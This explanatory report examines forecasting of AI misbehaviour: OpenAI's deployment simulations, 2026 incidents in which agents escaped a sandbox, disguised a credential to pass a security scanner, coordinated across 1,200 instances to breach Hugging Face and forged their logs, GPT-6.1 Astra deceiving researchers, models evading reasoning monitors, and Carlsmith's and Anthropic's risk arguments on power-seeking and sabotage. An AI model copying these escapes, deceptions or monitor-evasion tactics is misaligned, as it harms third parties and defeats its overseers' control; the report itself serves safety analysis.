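WildChat is much less useful for predicting how agents behave. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. For the six categories most relevant to agents, such as false claims of finished work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for misalignment as a whole, since these six make up most of the misalignment categories. Different ways of averaging might explain the discrepancy.

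Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four developers by how often an OpenAI model, acting as judge, found anything misaligned in their replies to WildChat users. For the 11 models that also appeared in an audit with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations, the two rankings were almost identical. The judge may have favoured other OpenAI models. The rankings may also agree because both mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, in which case they would reveal little about rare, dangerous behaviour.

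### Forecasts for later ChatGPT models

In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI still called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By the GPT-5.6 card in July, it had begun comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which cancels any bias the two simulations share.

The GPT-5.4 figures for hate show how this could help. The simulated rate rose 76%, from 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Applying that increase to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of 31, which is closer to the real 39 than the simulated 25.1. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content in the earlier comparison, the same method would have cut the median error from about 1.5 times to 1.25 times, while assuming no change would have given an error of about 1.4 times. The method would need a fresh test, because these calculations cover only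 a few categories and were made after the real rates were known.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, the simulation predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than for GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that this did not materially change the model's overall risk and went ahead. It also found no calculator hacking in the simulation. That result would have been weaker evidence in March, when the simulation missed most calculator hacking. By July, the simulation's median error in tests on GPT-5.5 was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment.

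After release, OpenAI could not fairly compare the forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card with the model's real rates, because it had changed its simulation and measurements too much since the card. It promised to make such comparisons possible in future. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and running them once more on the new data, even after building better ones.

OpenAI states that simulations have informed its mitigations and deployment decisions, but its announcement gives no example of a decision that they changed.

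### Failures the simulation can miss

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, but they recommend separate tests for rare disasters.

Old conversations contain few requests that only the new model could handle. If a release adds a tool, or users begin to trust the model with bigger jobs, the sample will underrepresent the resulting failures. Regenerating one turn also can't show how an agent's actions build up over a run of several days.

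A simulated reply also has no user to react to it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes finding failures after release by looking for conversations in which the user's mood worsened. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the model wrote one that deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained of losing all their data.

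The graders also often need the model's written reasoning to tell a lie from an honest mistake. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning did, so part of the fall from 73 serious flags to 34 could reflect poorer detection. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious actions, the two models would be equally bad if it caught only 37% of Astra's. A drop that large seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data, which the monitor can detect without the reasoning, but more plausible for deception.

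## OpenAI's autonomous agents in 2026: failures the tests missed and the decisions that followed

Deployment simulation needs old conversations to replay, so it works best for jobs that people already give to a model. In 2026 OpenAI was also running agents on jobs with little history, some lasting days, and twice the agents did things that OpenAI had not expected from its tests. OpenAI noticed the first incident while use of the model was still limited and monitored. In the second, agents taking a test broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI didn't find out for more than a week.

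### A model that kept trying

The first case is an internal model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. Around May 2026, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry.

In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules called for public submissions on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, but its sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep its actions from affecting the outside world, blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up when this happened. This one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then submitted its entry. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method,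 and a series of later record-breaking entries cite it.

In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had shown neither problem, probably in part because they were too short. If a model needs an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, it won't escape in any of a thousand 20-minute tests. The shield-collecting agent's fault also appeared only in longer runs.

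OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained them to remember better. It also added a monitor that can pause the work and alert the user. The monitor follows the whole session because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. Forgetting instructions might explain the results posted in the wrong place, but it can't explain the disguised credential, so better memory alone would not have been enough.

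OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts. The model also doesn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour when a task is replayed, so a harmless rerun may be due more to chance than to the safeguards.

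The severity ratings are debatable too. One action the safeguards missed was a command to stop every process on a machine that the model had permission to stop. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran. A forecaster should account for what such a command would usually do, since the next one may not time out.

OpenAI restored limited access based on this test. By 20 July, several weeks had passed without any serious circumvention that it knew of. By the rule of three, 300 sessions without a serious circumvention would show with 95% confidence that one happens in at most about 1% of sessions, but OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions there were. The decision still seems reasonable, because few people had access and both the monitor and the users could stop the model.

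### What OpenAI asked its agents to do in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The delegated goal was a good score, a proxy for hacking skill. The test led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, datasets and code for AI developers and had no part in the test.

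OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it left off safeguards used in its public products. It relied on isolation to keep the test safe. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, though they could install software through an internal service.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Stuck agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another through the internal service, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Agents also reached the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them with previously unknown security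 flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and some copied private data and code.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not said that the research model is the long-running one described above.

Most of the trouble came from tasks that the agents could not do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way at all. Claude Opus 4.6 had cheated far more on impossible problems than on difficult ones,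 so a forecaster who had counted ExploitGym's unsolved tasks could have predicted a lot of cheating before the test began, though it was much harder to predict that the cheating would reach another company's servers.

The number of agents involved was harder still to predict from tests of single agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% soon joined. Hypothetically, if one agent in 1,000 would start an attack by itself and 90% would join one already under way, the expected number of attackers among 500 agents running separately is 0.5. If the same 500 share a message board, there is a 39% chance that at least one starts an attack, in which case about 450 take part. This raises the expected number of attackers to about 177, although each agent's individual tendencies are the same.

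### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They had read ExploitGym's published paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they didn't simply submit them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

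OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags, so the attack gained them nothing. Searching the scorer for loopholes beforehand, as OpenAI could have done for the boat race, would not have revealed the agents' motive, which came from a mistaken belief about how the scorer worked.

OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but the evidence doesn't separate this motive well from an interest in the scorer. METR had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89. When it had to name one main motive, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.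 If METR is right, keeping every solution off the internet would not have removed the agents' main reason to attack.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but METR found that such doubts rarely changed what agents did. A few refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system).

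The agents almost never considered reporting misbehaviour to a person. In about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, METR found between three and six agents that considered it (less than 0.5%) and none that did it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others saw no easy way to do it, and some took their concerns to the message board instead. A principal should expect agents to report one another's misbehaviour very rarely unless they have a clear instruction to do so and somewhere to report.

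### How far to trust the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more records each time. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account and limited direct quotations of agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the removed information was important to its conclusions.

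Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later. Either way, the investigators could not examine the warning signs in May or the week after the attack, when agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

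The limits on what the investigation could ask matter more for forecasting. OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well the safeguards worked. A forecaster would need all of these answers to estimate the chance of a repeat. The investigators also had no access to the research model, so they could not rerun it under different conditions.

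Their evidence also has weaknesses. The records were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR caught Sol making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol lied. In about 7% of the records, agents had made the log show a different command from the one they ran. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but METR acknowledges that better forgeries would have been harder to notice.

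The main findings depend less on these judgements. The messages themselves show that the agents communicated on a large scale, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. Claims that agents almost never did something, such as hide from people, are less certain because they depend on Sol having noticed the exceptions.

### What OpenAI expected before the attack

OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox and had set its controls according to its understanding of the threat at the time. A judgement stated this generally contains no number to revise when new evidence arrives, and a good deal of evidence arrived that spring. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report reconstructing the events.

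| Date in 2026 | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the internal software service | No response recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet from a task meant to have no access | A team noticed this and the notes at about this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the service | Not yet aware of it |
| 27 June | Explored the internal network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
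| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, closed the known flaws and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Resumed the tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

A rough forecast was possible on 7 July, because agents had broken through their restrictions twice in the previous six weeks, on 26 May and 26 June. If such events happened at random at that rate, the chance of another within a week would be 1 − e^(−2/6), or about 28%. There was reason to lower that estimate because of OpenAI's repairs, and to raise it because the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the internet. OpenAI already used monitors to read agents' reasoning in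 much of its other work, but they were not running on these tests. Even a 3% chance of another break would probably have justified switching them on.

OpenAI had anticipated that agents might escape to the internet, since it had built controls to prevent this. It underestimated the chance, and a record of past escapes could have corrected the estimate. It seems not to have considered that hundreds of isolated agents might organise themselves and work together, so more careful estimates of the risks it had anticipated would not have covered this one. Developers can search for failures they haven't anticipated, as OpenAI does by auditing simulated conversations, and they can limit the harm from failures regardless of cause.

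By July, some people at OpenAI knew about the message board. A team had seen agents using it in May, and the responders of 27 June had described it. But the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know that it existed or what it meant. They could have made a better forecast if staff had passed on what they had seen.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the system with this incident in mind, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind of failure. OpenAI also found that its standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym. If one agent in 100 compromised it under test conditions, fewer than one in 10,000 would do so under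 ordinary conditions. OpenAI's forecasts for its customers may have been sound, while its tests carried a far greater risk that nobody had forecast separately.

### How one investigator's expectations changed

Cotra has since written, in a personal capacity, about what she got wrong before she saw the evidence. She had expected a handful of agents that had escaped separately, or several launched by one agent, but found 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated. She had thought reports of agents leaving notes might be a misunderstanding. She had also assumed the agents were looking for answers to their tasks. She was surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, and that they put so much effort into altering their records.

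Nobody can score these expectations, because the event had already happened and Cotra gave no probabilities. They are still useful evidence of how hard the details were to foresee. Cotra studies AI risk professionally and knew the outline of the incident, but the details were well outside what she had imagined. Someone with less information in June could hardly have been expected to list them.

Her forecasts have become more pessimistic. To her, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model that keep running inside an AI company without the company's permission. She later clarified that she was forecasting this ability and did not expect a takeover within six months.

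No event could prove "more than half of the way" wrong. The forecast about rogue deployment is easier to test, though someone would have to measure the ability safely, and a deployment that stayed hidden would be recorded as none found. A less alarming reading of the evidence is that the agents very persistently pursued a high score and had no wider aim. METR's finding that they tampered with records to fool the scorer rather than people supports this reading, but their willingness to sacrifice their own scores for other agents is harder to explain this way.

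### What OpenAI decided next

Before July, OpenAI had to decide whether a test could safely continue, and afterwards it had to decide whether training could. The table lists its main decisions. The dates of the first three come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and its announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

| Decision | New evidence | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks of training; staff moved to security and safety |
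| Largest planned training run held until 28 August | The same, with a need to check the new safeguards on smaller runs | Significant cost and delay, with no figure given |
| Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September | OpenAI rated its hacking ability Critical, the highest level in its safety framework | Most users can't use its full hacking ability |
| Pause in training and internal use of the most capable models, ended 1 October | A research model reached the internet again | 11 days |
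| GPT-6.1 Astra's October release cancelled | Internal tests of its behaviour | The planned release and its expected improvements |

The evidence behind the August pauses was stronger about OpenAI's defences than about its next models. The attack showed that the sandbox could fail and that the monitors had not covered the tests, but not how often a new model would behave like the research model. However, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on. This made it riskier to start an even larger run and hope that the behaviour would not return.

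Under the threshold rule, a pause makes sense when another escape is likely enough to justify the delay. Losing a few weeks sets back a company that is racing others, but OpenAI could measure that setback and recover from it. It used the time to strengthen isolation and to require monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the work.

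The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra mainly reduces the risk of misuse by people, because it limits who may ask for help with hacking. It does less to prevent an agent from turning to hacking on its own when an ordinary job gets difficult, which was the problem in July. For that, OpenAI relies on the model's training and on monitoring, which it requires whenever a model of Astra's class uses tools inside the company.

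### The September pause and how it ended

Within weeks of the August overhaul, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This was evidence that OpenAI was still too confident that its models were isolated. But it responded much faster. In September, it paused work on its most capable models on about the day of the escape, whereas in July it took its first steps to stop the test 11 days after the agents first accessed the internet.

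By then the July incident also looked less like a single accident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review of past activity led OpenAI to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised acts by its agents. In one incident, in Australia in June, an agent researching public healthcare spending ran into obstacles, entered a government statistics service and then gained access to three more government systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. Australian authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them.

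The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs with agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, or 8% (95% interval roughly 4.5% to 14%). These were hacking tests, and some were difficult or impossible to complete as set, so the rate would be a poor forecast for ordinary office work. But the result suggests that agents' behaviour in July was not unique to OpenAI's test.

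Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our ...".

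This assurance is limited, because the agents in July had not taken a trivial route either. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood disclosed flaws they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

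Two independent searches can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose each finds 10 flaws, and five of these are the same. Each search has caught half of what the other found, so each seems to find about half of all the flaws. This suggests a total of 20, of which 15 are known and five are not. The estimate would be too low if some flaws are harder for both searches to find, which is likely. Still, a developer could judge the risk of restarting better from this estimate than from a list of completed repairs.

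### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected a major improvement, particularly in work without human help. In internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said it did not meet the requirements for staying within a task, getting authorisation and communicating with the user.

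etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026), from a Hong Kong financial news service, adds that Jain described the model as having got worse in two respects. It also reports that an OpenAI employee who works on agent safety called the previous months "hell" for the company's safety staff, a cost that doesn't appear in any count of lost training days.

This is the clearest case here of a pre-deployment evaluation changing a release decision. OpenAI had evidence about the model's aims as well as its ability, and it acted before customers had delegated anything to the model. The improvement it gave up was closely tied to the risk, because an agent that needs less supervision is more useful but also has more opportunities to exceed its instructions before anyone notices.

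Nobody can observe what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public use, so the forecast behind the decision can't be scored. A company that cancels every release it expects to go badly never learns how many of those forecasts were too pessimistic. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting a small group use such a model under close monitoring and comparing its behaviour with the forecast, as it did with the long-running model. But after the events of July and September, it had good reason to think that even limited use might cause serious harm.

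OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This is a communication problem, and communication was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. Outsiders would need results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests to tell whether OpenAI had largely fixed the problem or had accepted more of it.

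GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. thezvi argues that similar test scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. Suppose two models each misbehave in 1% of tests, but never in a test they recognise. If the older model recognises 10% of the tests and the newer one 40%, they misbehave in about 1.1% and 1.7% of the tests they don't recognise. The newer model would misbehave about 50% more often in real use, despite the identical score.

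## Forecasts made by argument: Carlsmith's estimate and developers' risk reports

Delegating to AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so forecasters have no past cases from which to calculate a probability. They have to break the catastrophe into steps, judge each step on the available evidence, and combine the results. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, uses this method to estimate the risk that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

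Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, and an agent can't pursue its goal once someone has switched it off. An agent with a goal its makers did not intend may therefore try to gain power over people and keep it. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

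| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
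| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. His note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed his mind about.

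Modest changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the overall estimate. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and five to the last raises the estimate to 12.7%, and subtracting the same amounts lowers it to 1.7%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures give about 1% and 40%, and he says that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood. Someone who thinks that events since 2021 have shown the first two premises to be true would get 9.9% without changing the other four probabilities.

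A range from 1% to 40% is too wide to settle most decisions. The probabilities assigned to each premise are more useful than the total, because they show where a decision could make a difference. Halving any one of them halves the total, and developers have far more influence over what they deploy than over whether powerful AI becomes possible.

### Does multiplying premises bias the result?

One objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy, is that an argument with many steps tends to produce a low estimate whatever its subject, because people hesitate to give any claim a very high probability. If six premises each deserve 90%, the estimate should be 53%, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each one 80% gets 26%.

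Forecasters also find it hard to estimate a premise's probability as if the earlier premises were true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is a hard problem. If it is hard, two premises each independently have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But if the first premise is true, the problem is probably hard, which raises the chance of the second to 68%. The chance that both are true is therefore 34%.

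Carlsmith acknowledges both problems, and adds that his total is a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for instance if a dangerous system escaped before anyone chose to deploy it. He replies that estimating the final probability directly has the opposite fault of hiding how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doesn't put much weight on this result because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

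Carlsmith also thinks his estimate may be too high, because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discusses AI risk with are already worried about it.

### Why informed people might deploy a dangerous system

If engineers couldn't build aeroplanes that stayed in the air, people would stop flying. Safety failures are also expensive. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes had direct costs of about $20 billion. A developer whose system seized power would lose far more, so the third and fourth premises need some explanation of why anyone would take the risk.

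Carlsmith accepts that developers won't intentionally deploy a system that plainly misbehaves, because it would be of little use to them. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits that expectation. Carlsmith is more concerned about systems that are useful and behave well in tests.

Part of his explanation is that a developer bears only some of the harm. Suppose that a deployment is worth 10 if it goes well, and that if it fails the developer loses 90 and everyone together loses 9,990. Deploying is then worthwhile for the developer if the chance of failure is below 10%, but for everyone together only if it is below 0.1%. If both sides agree that the risk is 2%, they can still disagree about whether to deploy, because the developer expects to gain 8 and everyone together should expect to lose 190.

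Competition makes this worse. If the developer would lose 20 by holding back, because a rival would take its customers, it does better to deploy at any risk below 30%. The more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to be reckless or mistaken, as in the unilateralist's curse. Carlsmith doesn't claim that competition always has this result. Drug companies also compete hard, and he suggests that regulation, legal liability and market pressure may stop them from cutting corners on safety.

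People would also be tempted to use a power-seeking AI system because it is useful. Carlsmith imagines scientists who have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of either. Even people who knew this would find it hard to resist asking them for a vaccine during a pandemic, and each new use would give the chimpanzees more influence outside the laboratory.

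Good behaviour in tests may also be deceptive. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous. If safe systems always pass the tests and dangerous ones pass 30% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to 7%. If dangerous systems understand what the testers want and pass every time, the chance stays at 20%. A developer who wrongly assumes the first case will deploy the system on a forecast that is about a third of what it should be.

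### Would deployed agents be misaligned enough?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this reasoning doesn't establish how badly misaligned the deployed agents would be. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow humanity. The argument works only if the agents care so little about humanity losing power, or so much about something else, that they would accept that loss.

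Thorstad also separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

The usual evidence for severe misalignment is specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad replies that many of the examples come from very simple systems, and that none shows misalignment that severe. He argues that a language model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge should be much less likely to confuse collecting keys with opening chests, as one game-playing agent did. He also told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would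 give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do, because a model can understand an objection without acting on it. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict their own behaviour poorly, and ethical doubts rarely stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Thorstad's point about degree is stronger. The July agents seem to have been aiming for a high score, and nothing they did showed a willingness to disempower humanity. But Thorstad asks whether a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, and Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems together do a great deal of damage. Showing that an argument fails to establish its conclusion also doesn't show that the conclusion is improbable. Carlsmith already gives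 the third premise only a 40% chance of being true, and a reader whom Thorstad persuaded to lower that to 4% would get an overall estimate of 0.5%.

### Scoring a forecast for 2070

Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. His overall estimate would be hard to score even if they were precise. A catastrophe might leave nobody to score it, and if none happens by 2070, a forecast of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of 10% gets 0.01, but one outcome can't show which was better calibrated.

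The argument's intermediate steps are easier to check. The fourth premise sets a threshold of $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith's figures imply a 13.5% chance that the first four premises all hold. People could measure the damage, though they might disagree about how much of it came from AI systems seeking power.

He also wrote that if alignment proved difficult, developers would probably first catch weaker systems lying, breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources. He called these events "warning shots". The incidents of 2026 closely match that description, which counts in favour of his reasoning, although he gave no probability or date for such events.

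Much of his 35% chance that the fourth premise is false rests on people responding well to such warnings. He gave several reasons they might not. Developers might train away the visible behaviour without fixing its cause, or some might carry on despite the warnings. More capable systems would also be better at predicting what their overseers can catch. Fewer incidents in 2027 would therefore be ambiguous evidence about the fourth premise.

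### Anthropic's case that sabotage was unlikely

A developer can make the same kind of argument about an existing model and support it with tests. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October, contains the company's first published argument of this kind, about Claude Opus 4. The report was a rehearsal, since the model was already in use and Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report for models at that level of ability.

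The full report by Anthropic (2025) concerns sabotage risk, meaning the risk that the model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its case rests on three claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable on complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
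- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

One test of the second claim, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 could reason in writing before acting, it never managed to avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic admits it may not have elicited the model's best possible performance.

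The report then assesses nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. For each, it considers how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the actions would be. Frequent misbehaviour should reveal a consistent goal, and difficult misbehaviour should produce visible failures. If monitoring has an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful action, a plan that needs 100 such actions has a 0.6% chance of going unnoticed, compared with 95% for a plan that needs only one.

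A single, simple act is therefore the hardest to rule out. Anthropic thought that leaking its confidential information was the most likely of the nine to cause a significant incident, because a leak takes little skill and only has to happen once. But it judged that a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct routes would.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability because its staff didn't think they understood the nine routes well enough to agree on a number. Without one, the conclusion is hard to use in a decision. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.5%, a reader who takes "very low" to mean 0.1% will accept the risk, while one who takes it to mean 1% will reject it.

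The report is more exact about what would undermine it. It lists findings that would call parts of the argument into question, including:

- a newly trained model in wide use that has not gone through a fresh alignment audit, which is a search for dangerous goals and behaviour
- an audited model that attempts an unexpected and seriously misaligned action
- a new method that at least halves Opus 4's failure rate on a sabotage test
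- a model working in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does.

Anyone can turn such a list into forecasts. For example, Anthropic could have stated the chance that an audited model would attempt a seriously misaligned action within a year, and readers could have scored that forecast a year later.

### What METR accepted and disputed

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and let it ask for more evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report's conclusion and finds little risk from any of the nine routes. It lists three significant disagreements and nine minor ones, but METR thought none of them serious enough to change the conclusion.

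The main dispute is about reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic argued that a deceptive model would have to plan its deception in text, where monitors would probably see it. METR replied that simple deception might not require written reasoning, because training could teach a model to behave well whenever something looks like a test. A monitor that relies on written reasoning would then miss every case, and the calculation that makes long plans look very likely to fail would no longer apply.

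During the review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the content of the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

METR was also unpersuaded by some of the evidence on reward hacking. Anthropic had found that mentions of hacks in the model's reasoning declined at about the same rate as visible hacks, and took this as a sign that the model wasn't learning to hide them. METR answered that nobody knows what the two rates would look like if the model were learning to hide hacks. It added that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data.

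METR recommended making more predictions about models' performance in advance, so that surprises would be noticeable. The terms used for risk levels are also imprecise. METR's review calls the risk "low" in its opening summary and "very low" in a later passage, yet in 2026 Anthropic treated a change from one of these terms to the other as worth reporting.

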